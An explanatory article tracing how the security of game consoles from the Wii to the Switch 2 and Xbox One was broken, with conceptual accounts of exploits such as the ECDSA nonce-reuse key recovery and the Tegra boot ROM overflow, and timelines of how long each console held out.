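Hackers defeated the security of the Wii's disc drive first, as they had on the Xbox 360. Chips fitted to the drive let people play copied games but not run their own programs. bushing and colleagues said these chips had left the Wii "pretty much broken from the beginning", but gave no date.

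bushing showed the first unsigned code on a Wii at the congress of December 2007. The group called its first method the Twiizer attack. They shorted some of the connections that tell the memory chips which location to use, so that a request for a permitted location returned the contents of a forbidden one. No flaw in the Wii's software was necessary for this. The Xbox 360's encrypted and checksummed memory was the only defence on the three consoles aimed at this sort of attack.

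The signature-check bug was simpler. Nintendo's start-up code compared the hash of a program with the hash inside its signature, but it used a routine meant for text, which stops when it reaches a zero byte. If both hashes began with a zero byte, the routine reported a match and ignored the rest. An attacker could keep making trivial changes to a program until its hash began that way, and so defeat the check without breaking the cryptography or obtaining the key.

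Nintendo could not safely replace the faulty code on consoles it had already sold. In a comment under Domke and Steil's August 2009 announcement, a writer who was apparently bushing expressed relief that Nintendo had so far changed its bootloaders only at the factory. The group estimated that 30 million of the 73 million Wiis sold by late 2010 were made before the fix. Owners of those consoles could install BootMii, the group's alternative bootloader, which started before the system software and could repair a console that a failed modification had left unusable.

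Buyers of later Wiis lost that option, but they did not have to wait for a new break, as buyers of the slim Xbox 360 had, because hobbyists kept finding flaws in games and in the Wii's menu that let them run homebrew. Nintendo released nine system updates in three years, and bushing and colleagues counted only one with a feature that anyone would want. By September 2010 the Homebrew Channel, their program for launching unofficial software, had a million users, a little over 1% of Wii owners.

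### The PlayStation 3: three attacks in a year

From launch, Sony let PlayStation 3 owners install Linux through a feature called OtherOS. This should not count as a system-level break, because Sony allowed it and the hypervisor kept Linux away from games and from the console's full graphics hardware. Hackers did find a way to use the 3D graphics from Linux, but Sony closed it with an update. OtherOS does meet the literal definition of a system-level break, since it ran unsigned code with the privileges of an operating system, and counting it would put the PlayStation 3's time to first break at zero months.

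In September 2009 Sony released a slim PlayStation 3 without OtherOS, saying it wanted to save money. fail0verflow later ran Linux on the slim with hardly any changes, and cited this as evidence that Sony had no technical reason for removing OtherOS.

George Hotz, already known for breaking the iPhone, took control of the PlayStation 3's hypervisor in January 2010. The hypervisor keeps a list of which parts of memory the operating system may use. When the operating system gives up a part, the hypervisor removes it from the list. Working from Linux, Hotz disturbed the memory connection at that moment so that the removal did not take effect. The operating system could then still write to memory that the hypervisor treated as free. If the hypervisor happened to store a new list of permissions there, Hotz could edit it to gain access to everything.

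That was 38 months after launch, and it meets the definition of a system-level break. Steil's post does not count it as one, because it "did not lead to a working hack of the security system". bushing and colleagues called it academic because it needed awkward hardware, often failed, and gave people a copy of the hypervisor that they did not know how to use. The next date is a better choice for readers who care only about practical effects. But the 2007 Wii demonstration was not a tool for the public either, and the two consoles should be judged by the same standard.

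Sony responded in April 2010 with an update that removed OtherOS from older consoles. Owners could keep OtherOS by refusing the update, but they then lost online play. In August a USB device called PSJailbreak went on sale. Steil attributes it to an Australian company, OzMods, but fail0verflow said only that it seemed to come from the southern hemisphere and that they had no proof.

PSJailbreak emulated a set of USB devices. One of them reported a normal data length the first time the console read it and a different length the second time. The operating system did not handle the change correctly, so it overwrote part of its own memory and then ran the attacker's code. The attack did not compromise the hypervisor or the security processor, but owners could still copy games to the hard disk and play them because the hypervisor never checked whether the code that the operating system ran was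 signed.

The Xbox 360's hypervisor did make that test, which is the main reason that copied games did not lead to unsigned programs on the console. Sony's hypervisor effectively kept Linux and the games system apart, but this had little to do with stopping piracy.

After Sony fixed the USB flaw, attackers imitated a device that Sony's repair centres used to put consoles into a service mode. They then used a leaked service program to reinstall the old, vulnerable software. The Xbox 360 had fuses to prevent such downgrades, but the PlayStation 3 relied on blocklists, which attackers could also replace with older versions.

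### How outsiders worked out Sony's private keys

On 29 December 2010 fail0verflow announced something worse. The group had calculated several of the private keys that Sony used to sign programs.

Sony used a signature method called ECDSA. To sign a program whose hash is e with a private key k, the signer picks a fresh random number m. The signature is a pair of numbers, R and S. R depends only on m, and

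S = (e + kR) / m,

with all arithmetic done modulo a fixed large number. Somebody who sees one signature knows e, R and S but not k or m, and cannot find two unknowns from this one equation. A second signature normally brings a second equation and a third unknown, since m is new each time.

Sony used the same m every time. Two signatures then give

S₁ = (e₁ + kR) / m and S₂ = (e₂ + kR) / m.

Subtracting one from the other removes k, so that

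m = (e₁ − e₂) / (S₁ − S₂),

and putting m back into the first equation gives the private key:

k = (mS₁ − e₁) / R.

Recovering the key requires only school algebra and avoids the hard mathematical problem that ECDSA depends on. A signature made with the recovered key is as valid as one of Sony's, so the console cannot distinguish between them.

To calculate a given key, the group first needed an unencrypted copy of the program that checked the signatures. Another flaw helped them get it. One of the PlayStation 3's protected loaders copied a blocklist into its private memory without limiting its size, so an oversized list overwrote the loader's own code. By the time of the talk, the group had keys for the operating system and software packages, but not for the hypervisor or games. The live demonstration was not ready, and they hoped to give it the next day.

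In their talk, bushing and colleagues showed a slide comparing the security features of four consoles, and crossed out the PlayStation 3's features one by one as the talk went on. By the end, the only important ones left were the boot ROM and the separation between games and operating system.

### fail0verflow's table of devices

Steil, who was not a member of the group, joined the talk to present a table he had first shown in 2007. The table covers set-top boxes, phones and music players as well as consoles.

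| Device | Year given | Time to hack | Stated motive | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 2 | 1999 | Unknown | Piracy | None |
| dbox2 (television receiver) | 2000 | 3 months | Linux | Pay-TV decoding |
| GameCube | 2001 | 12 months | Homebrew | Piracy |
| Xbox | 2001 | 4 months | Linux, homebrew | Piracy |
| iPod | 2001 | Under 12 months | Linux | None |
| Nintendo DS | 2004 | 6 months | Homebrew | Piracy |
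| PSP (Sony handheld) | 2004 | 2 months | Homebrew | Piracy |
| Xbox 360 | 2005 | 12 months | Linux, homebrew | Leaked keys |
| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | 4 years, then 12 months | Homebrew, piracy | Piracy |
| Wii | 2006 | 1 month | Linux | Piracy |
| Apple TV | 2007 | 2 weeks | Linux | Piracy of its media software |
| iPhone | 2007 | 11 days | Homebrew, SIM unlocking | Piracy |
| iPad | 2010 | 1 day | Homebrew | Piracy |

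Steil saw a fairly clear link between the quality of a device's security and how long it lasted, with two exceptions, the GameCube and the PlayStation 3. The GameCube had weak security but lasted a year, which he thought was because hackers were busy with the Xbox, a more powerful machine released at about the same time.

The times are rough. The Wii's time of one month is the hardest to accept, since bushing said in the same talk that the console first ran unsigned code in December 2007, a year after launch. One month would fit the drive chips better, but then Linux would be the wrong motive. GamesIndustry.biz repeated the figure without explaining it. The iPhone's time was one month in the 2007 version and 11 days in the later one, also without explanation. The table also lists fuses for the PlayStation 3, but the security feature comparison in the same slides lists anti-downgrade fuses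 only for the Xbox 360.

The motives listed in the table depend on which attacks it includes. It mostly records attacks that let people run their own programs, and the people who want that are mostly interested in homebrew and Linux. If it also included the disc drives of the Xbox 360 and the Wii, piracy would be the motive for the first successful attack on both. One commenter under Steil's post, who claimed to have developed such an attack, said that homebrew was usually a cover for piracy. Another replied that hackers who wanted homebrew did nearly all the original work, and that modchip sellers came later. Both spoke mainly from personal experience, and neither offered a count.

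### Counting from the day Sony removed Linux

According to fail0verflow, the PlayStation 3 lasted because the people able to break it could already run Linux on it through OtherOS and had no reason to try. marcansoft (2010), one of the four speakers, wrote on the day of the talk that nobody who knew what they were doing had cared about the console until Sony released the slim model. Steil suggested in his post that with OtherOS in place, the PlayStation 3 would have been the first system never to be hacked.

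On this view, the time to the first break should be measured from when Sony removed the option to install Linux. Sony removed it from the slim model first and from older models seven months later, so there are two possible start dates.

| Event | Date | Months from launch | Months from the slim | Months from removal on older consoles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slim released without Linux | September 2009 | 34 | 0 | – |
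| Hotz controls the hypervisor | January 2010 | 38 | 4 | 3 months before |
| Linux removed from older consoles | April 2010 | 41 | 7 | 0 |
| PSJailbreak | August 2010 | 45 | 11 | 4 |
| Private keys calculated | December 2010 | 49 | 15 | 8 |

Steil's revised figure of 12 months comes closest to the 11 months between the slim model's release and PSJailbreak. No count from April 2010 produces it. His earlier figure of four years fits the 49 months from the console's launch to the talk, so the two figures in his table seem to have different end points as well as different starting points. Counting from the slim's release instead of the launch shortens the time the PlayStation 3's security lasted from 45 months to 11 if both counts end at PSJailbreak, or from 38 months to 4 if both end at Hotz's attack.

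April 2010 is a poor starting point because Sony removed Linux support from older consoles only after Hotz had succeeded. The release of the slim is a better one, although older consoles could still run Linux then, and Hotz used one that did. Commenters disagreed about whether the slim influenced his attack. One thought he attacked the console simply because nobody else had broken it. Another insisted in reply that he began after the slim appeared and was looking for vulnerabilities it might share.

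The dates give fail0verflow's explanation some support. OtherOS let every owner run code directly above the hypervisor, while attackers on other consoles had to find a flaw to get that far. Hotz's method was also broadly similar to the one that had worked on the Wii after 13 months. Yet nobody showed such an attack on the PlayStation 3 for 38 months, which suggests that few capable people were trying. Once they did try, they found serious mistakes within a year.

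The Linux option explains the delay in playing copied games less well. People who wanted to play copies gained nothing from Linux. On the Xbox 360, they could use modified drive software within six months of launch. On the PlayStation 3, they had to wait 45 months, and then they played copies from the hard disk without modifying the drive. Steil argues that companies usually build on what hobbyists have discovered, so a console that hobbyists ignore is also safer from pirates. He admitted that PSJailbreak was an exception, since a company released it before hobbyists had a break of their own and piracy seemed to be a key motive, but he thought Hotz's work might have helped its makers start. Another commenter doubted that anybody could have developed and manufactured the device in the four months after April 2010. If so, its makers were already working on it while millions of PlayStation 3s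 could still run Linux, and how much the option helped security can be judged only from later consoles, which the section on factors covers.

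## 2012 to 2026: later PlayStation and Nintendo consoles

Nintendo and Sony released five new home consoles between 2012 and 2025, and hackers achieved a system-level break on each within 25 months of launch. From the PlayStation 4 onward, however, most attacks on Sony's consoles worked only on machines whose owners had skipped months or years of updates. The Xbox One, released in the same month as the PlayStation 4, held out for more than a decade, as Schneier noted.

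The months below are calendar months, counted from November 2012 for the Wii U, November 2013 for the PlayStation 4, March 2017 for the Switch, November 2020 for the PlayStation 5 and June 2025 for the Switch 2.

### The Wii U: a month in private, a year in public

fail0verflow, the group that had worked out Sony's private keys, started on the Wii U before anyone could buy one. A few days before the launch, its members set up a program to collect Nintendo's software updates. Over the next 30 days they reached most of their goals and found "basically no security left to break into", according to fail0verflow's *The future of console homebrew (and a shot of Espresso)*.

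The slides for *Console Hacking 2013* (comex, marcan42 and svenpeter42, 2013) show that Nintendo corrected two of the Wii's main weaknesses in the Wii U. The new console's operating system kept programs apart and managed their memory, and the console checked a program's signature each time the program started. These changes delayed people who already knew the Wii well only briefly.

The abstract of *Console Hacking 2013* (Chaos Computer Club, 2013) describes a talk on how the console was broken in less than 31 days. That is the date of the private break. The group's earlier post had given no details, so the public date is that of the talk, at the December 2013 congress, 13 months after launch.

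A break that allowed copied games to run may have come sooner. On 1 May 2013, 6 months after launch, WiiKey announced that it had worked out the drive's authentication and the discs' encryption, and told readers to wait for a product. FutureFive New Zealand (2013) saw little reason to doubt the claim, but the announcement did not demonstrate the break, and WiiKey had a product to sell.

Conference timing explains part of the gap between the Wii U's private and public dates. Console makers often launch in November, in time for Christmas, and the Chaos Communication Congress meets in late December. Hackers who save a break for the congress therefore show it 1, 13, 25 or 37 months after launch. The Xbox 360, the Wii and the Wii U all have a system-level date of 13 months, and the PlayStation 4 has one of 25. A one-year difference between two consoles may be due to little more than hackers missing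 one year's congress.

### The PlayStation 4: no hypervisor and few attackers

fail0verflow did not expect to bother with the PlayStation 4. Its Wii U post called the next PlayStation and Xbox "glorified PCs" and argued that people who wanted to run their own software would do better with the gaming PC that Valve was planning. Two years later the group had changed its mind. fail0verflow's *Console Hacking 2015* (2015) gives two reasons: hacking consoles is fun, and the PlayStation 4 turned out to differ from a PC in interesting ways.

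The group showed Linux running on a PlayStation 4 at the December 2015 congress. Earlier that month, on 6 December, a hacker called CTurt announced a working attack on the kernel in a message reproduced on Exploit-DB, an archive of published attacks. Both events came 25 months after the console's launch.

The console's defences were weak, so some of that time probably reflects a lack of interest. qwertyoruiop, who worked with CTurt, explained in slides on ConsoleMods that the PlayStation 4's security depended entirely on its kernel. Sony had used a hypervisor on the PlayStation 3, but the PlayStation 4 had none, and its separate security processor was "basically powerless". An attacker first used a flaw in WebKit, the software that displays web pages, to run code inside the browser. A flaw in the kernel, which Sony based on the FreeBSD operating system, then gave the attacker control of the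 whole machine.

Getting a copy of the kernel to search for flaws was the hard part. According to *The First PS4 Kernel Exploit*, fail0verflow placed hardware on a connection between two of the PS4's chips and read out the version 1.01 kernel. Like all FreeBSD kernels, it contained the names of many of its routines, which made it easier to understand.

Sony had already closed the holes that CTurt made public. CTurt explained the first one because an update had fixed it. In January 2016, CTurt and qwertyoruiop (2016), in *Analysis of sys_dynlib_prepare_dlclose PS4 kernel heap overflow*, described another, which Sony had fixed at around version 2.00. They published no finished tool, but other people built several from their description, and qwertyoruiop says this became the usual way into the PlayStation 4 for years. fail0verflow's Linux loader worked only up to version 1.76. The Register (2016)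 warned that most people who tried it were more likely to ruin their console than to get Linux running.

Specter (2017), in *Sony Playstation 4 (PS4)*, described a later attack on PS4 firmware version 4.05, 49 months after launch. In May 2025, 138 months after launch, a developer released Lapse, which exploited a kernel flaw in versions up to 12.02. Sony had fixed the flaw in version 12.50, according to *PS5/PS4 “Lapse” Kernel exploit released* (2025). The first release of Lapse worked only on versions around 8.0, so other people had to adapt it to the other vulnerable versions.

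Whether a particular PlayStation 4 was open to attack therefore depended on when its owner had last updated it. The security of a console still on version 1.76 was broken by the end of 2015. Owners who installed every update were protected from Lapse and both of CTurt's attacks before they were published. The count of 25 months is correct for the model, but it doesn't apply to consoles that were kept up to date.

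### The Switch: a mistake in Nvidia's chip

The Switch had no ordinary web browser, but it used a hidden one to show the login pages of public Wi-Fi networks. Within two weeks of the launch, two hackers published attacks on this browser through a WebKit flaw that Nintendo had not fixed, according to The Verge's *Nintendo Switch’s secret browser has a flaw*. The attacks let them run code inside only one program, so this was not a system-level break.

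Warren reports in *Nintendo's Switch can be hacked to run custom apps and games* that hackers had Linux running on the Switch by February 2018. The console therefore lasted at most 11 months before a system-level break.

In April 2018, Kate Temkin of the hacking project ReSwitched released Fusée Gelée, an attack on the boot ROM of the Switch's main chip, the Tegra X1, as The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* (2018) reported. fail0verflow released its own version, ShofEL2, within a day. This boot-level break came 13 months after the console's launch. The Linux demonstration in February probably used the same flaw.

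The Tegra X1 has a recovery mode that accepts instructions over USB. The boot ROM's USB code contained a buffer overflow, so it could copy more data into a piece of memory than would fit. The extra data overwrote whatever came next in memory, and an attacker could arrange for the chip to run it. According to SC Magazine's *proof of concept released for nintendo switch arbitrary code attack*, this happened before the chip applied the restrictions that normally protect its boot ROM. Nintendo's signature checks could not stop the attacker's program because it took control before the chip reached them.

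No update can change a boot ROM, so Nintendo could fully secure the Switch only with a revised Tegra X1, as HotGamezNews' *Switch hacked* (2018) concluded. Every Switch on sale at the time had the flaw permanently.

Nvidia designed the Tegra X1, so the mistake was Nvidia's rather than Nintendo's. Nvidia also used the chip in its Shield media player, and Google used it in the Pixel C tablet. SiliconANGLE's *‘Unpatchable’ Nvidia Tegra X-1 flaw affects Nintendo Switch and other devices* (2018) noted that the attack could in theory work on any of them. A console maker that buys a chip used in other products inherits the supplier's mistakes, and people who attack those products may find flaws that also affect the console. Someone who had never touched a Switch could have found this flaw on a tablet. Still, Nintendo might have made a similar mistake in its own boot ROM, as it had with the faulty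 signature check in the Wii's start-up code.

Switches with a corrected chip must be timed separately, as the slim Xbox 360 was, because Fusée Gelée and ShofEL2 do not work on them. The figure of 13 months applies only to the earlier consoles. However, those consoles still let hackers decrypt and read Nintendo's software, which helped someone break the Switch 2 eight years later.

### The PlayStation 5: kernel first, hypervisor later

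Sony put a hypervisor beneath the PlayStation 5's operating system, so taking over the kernel no longer gave an attacker full control of the console. The table lists the attacks by the software versions they worked on.

| Date | What happened | Months | Consoles it reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Hackers claim decryption keys and open a hidden menu | 12 | No public attack |
| October 2022 | Attack on the kernel | 23 | Those with software about a year old |
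| October 2024 | First public files for attacking the hypervisor | 47 | Those below about version 3 |
| May 2025 | Lapse, an attack on the kernel | 54 | Up to version 10.01 |
| April 2026 | Linux loader | 65 | Original model, versions 3 and 4 |
| September 2026 | Relapse | 70 | Versions 7.00 to 13.60 |
| October 2026 | New attack on the hypervisor | 71 | Version 13.60 and below |
| October 2026 | Video of an apparent attack on the kernel | 71 | The newest version at the time |

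Two announcements in November 2021 fell just short of a system-level break of the PlayStation 5. fail0verflow said it had obtained keys for decrypting the console's system software, and Andy Nguyen, a security engineer at Google, opened a developer menu on a retail console. The Verge (2021) described both as steps towards a possible jailbreak, an attack that removes the maker's restrictions. Nguyen had presumably found a serious flaw to open the menu, but neither announcement showed unsigned code running.

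The October 2022 attack on the PlayStation 5 did meet the definition, 23 months after launch. *Modders have jailbroken the PlayStation 5 on year-old firmware* (Di Benedetto, 2022) reported that the attack gave users the developers' menu and let them install copied games, but that the copies would not play. On the PlayStation 4, control of the kernel had been enough to play copied games.

Another two years passed before anyone released files for attacking the hypervisor. The method, Byepervisor, worked only on very early software, and readers commenting on *PS5* (2024), a post on the console-hacking site Wololo, thought consoles still running it were almost impossible to find. One wrote that people were paying more than £1,000 for a used console with version 4.5, which was too new for Byepervisor. Another thought the attack mattered mainly because it let researchers decrypt the kernel and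 learn how the system worked.

Nguyen's Linux loader of 2026 also used a hypervisor flaw that Sony had already fixed. It turned original-model consoles on firmware versions 3 and 4 into Linux PCs, according to Tom's Hardware's *PS5 Linux loader goes public, turning ‘Phat’ consoles into full Linux PCs*. Sony's latest firmware was by then nine major versions ahead. In one demonstration, the PC edition of Grand Theft Auto V ran at 60 frames per second, according to Penguin Pulse's *PS5 Consoles Run Ubuntu 26.04 LTS and Steam Games via Hypervisor Exploit* (2026).

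### What leaked start-up keys do and do not allow

On 31 December 2025, someone posted what appeared to be the PlayStation 5's boot ROM keys. The CyberSec Guru's *PS5 ROM Keys Leaked* (2026) called them validated, and Notebookcheck and Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked* both relied on that account. Tom's Hardware added that its conclusions assumed the keys were valid, and Spilled's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked online* wrote only that they had "allegedly" leaked. The posting seems certain, but most of the evidence that the keys are genuine comes from one site.

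If the keys are genuine, outsiders can decrypt the PlayStation 5's bootloader and search it for security flaws. Sony cannot prevent this with an update, because the factory builds the keys into the chip. Sony can only use different keys in future chips.

The leaked keys let people read the bootloader but should not let anyone sign an altered one, because signing takes a private key, which Sony has no reason to put in any console. The keys that fail0verflow calculated in 2010 were so damaging because they were private keys.

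Some reports blur this distinction. Tom's Hardware says the console uses the leaked keys to check that the bootloader is valid, which would be alarming if the keys could also approve a forged one. Spilled says attackers would still need to find further flaws, which is consistent with the keys being unable to do so. The public attacks of 2026 are also consistent with this, since they went through the kernel and the hypervisor rather than a forged bootloader. The leaked keys may have helped people find the flaws used in those attacks, but nobody has shown that they did.

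### Relapse and the race to Grand Theft Auto VI

Until September 2026, Sony's updates had stayed well ahead of public attacks on the PlayStation 5. Then a hacker called Jordy found two flaws in how the console handled memory that a program had finished using. Jordy reported them to HackerOne, a company that pays rewards for such discoveries, and learned that somebody else had already reported them. With no reward on offer, Jordy announced plans to publish them, according to *PS5 Might Have A Real And Dangerous Jailbreak Coming Soon* (Parreno, 2026).

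Relapse appeared about three and a half weeks later. Antipov (2026) reported in *PS5 взломали почти до самой свежей прошивки* that it worked on versions 7.00 to 13.60, including on the more powerful PlayStation 5 Pro. The top of that range matches the versions Jordy had said were vulnerable, so Relapse probably used the same flaws.

A reward scheme normally gives the maker a head start, because the finder reports a flaw privately and the public learns of it only after an update. This time the head start was short. Sony had released version 14.00, which Relapse did not work on, only a couple of weeks earlier, and most consoles in shops still had older software, according to TechSpot's *A new PS5 jailbreak works on almost every firmware version* (2026). A buyer could therefore take home a vulnerable PlayStation 5 even after Sony had fixed the flaw.

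Relapse reportedly also ran copies of new games, including one that Sony had released two weeks earlier. Copied games therefore first ran no more than 70 months after launch, though they may have run much earlier on older software.

In October, the researcher Sonic-Iso extended the break to the hypervisor with a new attack, Byepervisor Reborn. It used a weakness that appeared briefly when the console woke from rest mode, and it let the attacker read and change the hypervisor's memory. *Le jailbreak de la PS5 franchit un cap décisif* (Matteo, 2026) reports that the attack worked on all software up to version 13.60, while earlier hypervisor attacks had worked only on very old versions. Sony fixed the weakness in version 14.10.

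Campbell (2026), in *The latest PlayStation firmware may have already been cracked*, reported that a video on 20 October appeared to show an attack on the kernel of the newest firmware version. If the video was genuine, the people who made it could break into even a fully updated PlayStation 5. Sony released version 14.20 by the next day. Harper (2026), in *Sony Patches PS5 Again*, reported that within hours somebody had code running on that version too, but only at the level of an ordinary program.

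Sony had a reason to hurry, because Grand Theft Auto VI was due on 19 November and free copies of such a popular game could have been very costly. Aurum (2026), in *PS5 Firmware 14.22 Is Out*, counted the 2 November update as Sony's third security release in five weeks. Parreno (2026), in *Hacker Confirms GTA 6 Won't Be Dumped On PS5's Latest Firmware*, reported that by mid-November Echo Stretch, who makes videos about PlayStation hacking, was telling people who hoped to copy the game on any version 14 software that their chances were poor.

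Sony also made version 14.23 compulsory for Grand Theft Auto VI. Compulsory updates are normally effective because owners who want to keep a vulnerable console have to give up new games. However, *GTA 6 tournerait déjà sur des PS5 jailbreakées malgré les restrictions* (Matteo, 2026) tentatively reports that hackers had the game running on older software a week after its launch. If the report is right, Sony secured updated consoles but failed to make those without the update useless.

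Parreno linked to a report that used PlayStation 5s cost 66% more than new ones, possibly because their older software let buyers jailbreak them. If so, buyers probably knew that they couldn't simply install that software on a new console.

*Sony Ps5 Jailbreak Exploit News* (Reed, 2026) reports that Sony released version 14.40, with more security fixes, at the start of December 2026. None of the system-level attacks described here works on it. In the 73 months since the PlayStation 5 launched, attackers have broken its kernel and hypervisor on most of the system software versions Sony has released, but a fully updated console is still locked.

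### The Switch 2: getting out of the game

David Buchanan ran custom code on the Switch 2 one day after its launch, using a flaw in one of the console's shared libraries to draw a chequerboard on the screen, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers discover Nintendo Switch 2 exploit one day after launch*. The attack chained together pieces of code already on the console in an order Nintendo did not intend. It did not compromise the kernel and could do very little, so it does not count as a system-level break.

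Neither does a second attack of this sort, from July 2026, 13 months after launch. Noorali (2026), in *Switch 2*, reports that it worked without an internet connection but could not run altered system software or copied games.

The important break of the Switch 2 came in October 2026, 16 months after launch. *jailbreaking the switch 2* (Hajhamid, 2026) described an attack that got out of a game and into the operating system, which Hajhamid believed was the first of its kind on the console. It needed no extra hardware and worked on version 23.0.1, the newest at the time. Its effects disappeared when the owner switched the console off (Harper, 2026, *Nintendo Switch 2 Defenses Shattered By First Jailbreak Without A Modchip*).

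Hajhamid worked with Codex, OpenAI's AI coding agent. Codex could press the buttons of a Switch and a Switch 2 and see their screens, and a small motorised lever pressed the power button after a crash. Codex started with the browser and diverted its execution, but could not do anything useful with that. The Switch 2 stops an attacker from reading the browser's code, puts a kind of signature on the addresses the browser jumps to, and checks most of those jumps.

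Games made for the original Switch were an easier target. The older console's processor does not support signed addresses, so its games were less likely to use them. Hackers could also decrypt and read the games because the console's boot ROM had been broken in 2018. Hajhamid chose SmileBASIC 4, which lets people write their own small programs. Codex found that SmileBASIC 4 checked a request against a limit by adding two numbers, and that a large enough total wrapped round to a negative number and passed the check. That mistake gave the attacker control of the game.

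Getting from the game to the operating system required another flaw. Nobody outside Nintendo could read the Switch 2's system software, but Hajhamid guessed that the part that manages files had changed little since the original Switch. That part copied a file's location into an area of memory that could be too small for it, much as the Tegra's boot ROM had done with data from USB. A flaw there was useful because, on the original Switch, the same part could supply other programs in decrypted form.

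Codex needed help to break the console. Hajhamid's first instruction to it failed, and the jailbreak took about two weeks of substantial work. Codex then added new characters to a Mario Kart game in a day as a demonstration.

This attack is a system-level break if the operating system includes more than the kernel. The Switch 2 has a very small kernel, and separate services handle jobs such as managing files. Hajhamid's code ran inside those services, had access to most of the console's hardware, and let people run homebrew and modify games. That is most of what owners want from a system-level break, so 16 months is the fairer figure. If a system-level break requires control of the kernel, the Switch 2 was still unbroken after 18 months. No boot-level break is public either. The console's Nvidia chip is a custom design, according to TechInsights' *Nintendo Switches to a Custom NVIDIA Tegra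 for the Switch 2* (2026), and Hajhamid's attack did not involve its boot ROM.

Nintendo appears to have removed SmileBASIC 4 from its online shop within a day or so of Hajhamid's announcement on 22 October. It had done the same with an earlier SmileBASIC on the 3DS, its previous handheld, after hackers used that program to run homebrew. *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only Exploit* (Doolan, 2026) reports that version 23.5.0 closed the hole in the operating system on 10 November, 19 days after the announcement. Flaws in SmileBASIC and other games still let people run code on an updated Switch 2, but only inside the game. The full attack still works only for owners who already had SmileBASIC and have not updated. They are probably a tiny share of all owners, as the console had sold more than 17 million units by the end of 2025.

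## 2013 to 2026: Xbox One and Xbox Series

Microsoft put the Xbox One on sale on 22 November 2013, according to Kotaku's *The ‘Unhackable’ Xbox One Has Finally Been Hacked, 12 Years After Release*. Hackers first broke its security in July 2024, 128 months after launch, by taking over the operating system that runs the console's apps. In March 2026, 148 months after launch, a researcher showed how to take control of the original model's boot ROM.

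The months below are calendar months, counted from November 2013 for the Xbox One and from November 2020 for its successor, the Xbox Series X and S.

### Designing against the owner

Tony Chen helped found Xbox Live before moving to console security in 2011, according to Microsoft's *Tony Chen*. GliGli's fault-injection attack on the Xbox 360 came out that August. Chen and his colleagues designed the Xbox One's main chip with AMD, so they could build defences against such attacks into the silicon.

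Under an old rule of computer security, a computer is no longer yours once an attacker has unrestricted physical access to it. Weston (2018) cited the rule in a set of Microsoft slides, *Hardening With Hardware*, and added, "We aspire to do more". For the Xbox One, that meant trying to resist physical attacks that cost up to the price of ten games, or about $600.

In the 2019 talk, Chen described a group that had bought several consoles, stripped the main chip layer by layer and worked out where to drill into it. 3mdeb took this to mean that the group had broken the console's security, but according to the talk's abstract, nobody had cracked the console for piracy or cheating. Both may be right, because an attack that needs a chip laboratory for every console would cost far more than ten games.

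The abstract makes the same claim about the PlayStation 4, and there it is wrong, since hackers had broken that console in 2015.

### What each defence was for

Most of the Xbox One's defences address a kind of attack that had worked on an earlier console.

| Defence | Attack it guards against | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| Security processor inside the main chip | Reading secrets off the circuit board | Original Xbox, 2002 |
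| Encrypted memory | Reading a running program through the memory's wires | Wii, 2007 |
| Separate virtual machines | Using a flaw in one game to control the console | Original Xbox, 2003 |
| Fuses and changing keys | Returning to an old, flawed version | Xbox 360, 2009 |
| Read-only system files | Making an attack survive a restart | Original Xbox, 2003 |
| Detection of glitches, random pauses | Making correct start-up code skip a check | Xbox 360, 2011 |

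The security processor starts before anything else in the console. *Platform Security processor (AMD PSP)*, by Emily, Torus and tuxuser, places it on the same piece of silicon as the main processor, so no exposed wires connect the two, although 3mdeb calls it a separate chip. Only code running on the security processor can use the console's most important keys. To open a game, the operating system seems to send the header of the game's file to the security processor, which decrypts that game's key and sends it back. An attacker who controlled the operating system might therefore steal the keys to individual games, but not the keys that protect all of them.

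*Bootloaders*, a page by the hobbyist group Xbox One Research, describes three start-up stages on the console's security processor. The first stage is in the boot ROM. Microsoft can replace the other two and all the software that follows them. Each stage has only the keys it needs, and those keys become unavailable when the next stage begins. According to the talk abstract on Thinkst, the keys also change with each software version, so breaking one version does not let an attacker decrypt or run later ones.

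The security processor also records which programs it has started. 3mdeb compares this to the security chip in a PC, which keeps the record in a register that no program can set directly. If the register holds r and the next program is P, the chip replaces r with

r′ = H(r, H(P)),

where H is the hash function. The final value depends on every program that has run and on their order, so a single altered program changes it. A record of this kind would help a console prove to Xbox Live that it had started only approved software. A commenter in crtasm's thread *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'*, on the forum Hacker News, lists such proof among the things the system does.

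The processor decrypts each game as it loads, then encrypts it with a different key before putting it in memory. The system files are read-only, and an update replaces them entirely, so switching the console off and on returns it to a state that Microsoft trusts.

In Xbox Wire's *Marc Whitten and Major Nelson Discuss Xbox One Architecture*, Microsoft described the console as having three operating systems in one. Xbox One Research's *FAQ* explains what each one does. HostOS, the smallest at about 90 megabytes, controls the hardware and starts the other two. SystemOS runs the menus and apps, and a third system runs games. SystemOS and the games system each run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the hypervisor keeps separate from everything else. A flaw like the one in the original Xbox's James Bond game would therefore give an attacker control of only the virtual machine that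 runs games.

### Developer mode

Since 2016, Microsoft has let owners switch an ordinary Xbox One into a developer mode and install their own apps, including emulators, which imitate older consoles. The mode, which Kotaku calls a subscription, also works on the Xbox Series and was still available when Kotaku wrote about it in March 2026.

Xbox One owners had no official way to run their own software until developer mode came, between 26 and 37 months after launch, whereas PlayStation 3 owners had Linux from the start. No system-level break of the Xbox One is known from the period before developer mode.

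A console in developer mode loads a different set of keys. According to Xbox One Research, it then can't use the keys that decrypt retail games, and developer mode and retail mode share almost no files or settings. Microsoft could therefore give hobbyists access to SystemOS without also giving them access to retail games.

A Hacker News commenter recalled a Microsoft developer saying this mode was meant to deter hacking. Modern Vintage Gamer, who makes videos about game hardware, similarly argued that most people who want to jailbreak a console want emulators, which Xbox One owners already had. Kotaku found this persuasive. Along with the console's design, it may help explain why the Xbox One's security lasted so long.

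### Ten years of partial attacks

Hackers took an interest in the Xbox One from the start. According to ConsoleMods Wiki's *Xbox One:Scene History*, one of them copied the contents of a game six days before the console's launch, and someone copied the console's internal flash storage three days after launch. Neither copy gave anyone a way to run unsigned code.

| Date | What happened | Months |
|---|---|---|
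| November 2013 | The Xbox One goes on sale | 0 |
| 2016 | Microsoft introduces developer mode | 26 to 37 |
| March 2017 | A browser attack reveals memory addresses | 40 |
| June 2018 | Hobbyists gain an administrator account in developer mode | 55 |
| July 2024 | Release of Collateral Damage, an attack on the SystemOS kernel | 128 |
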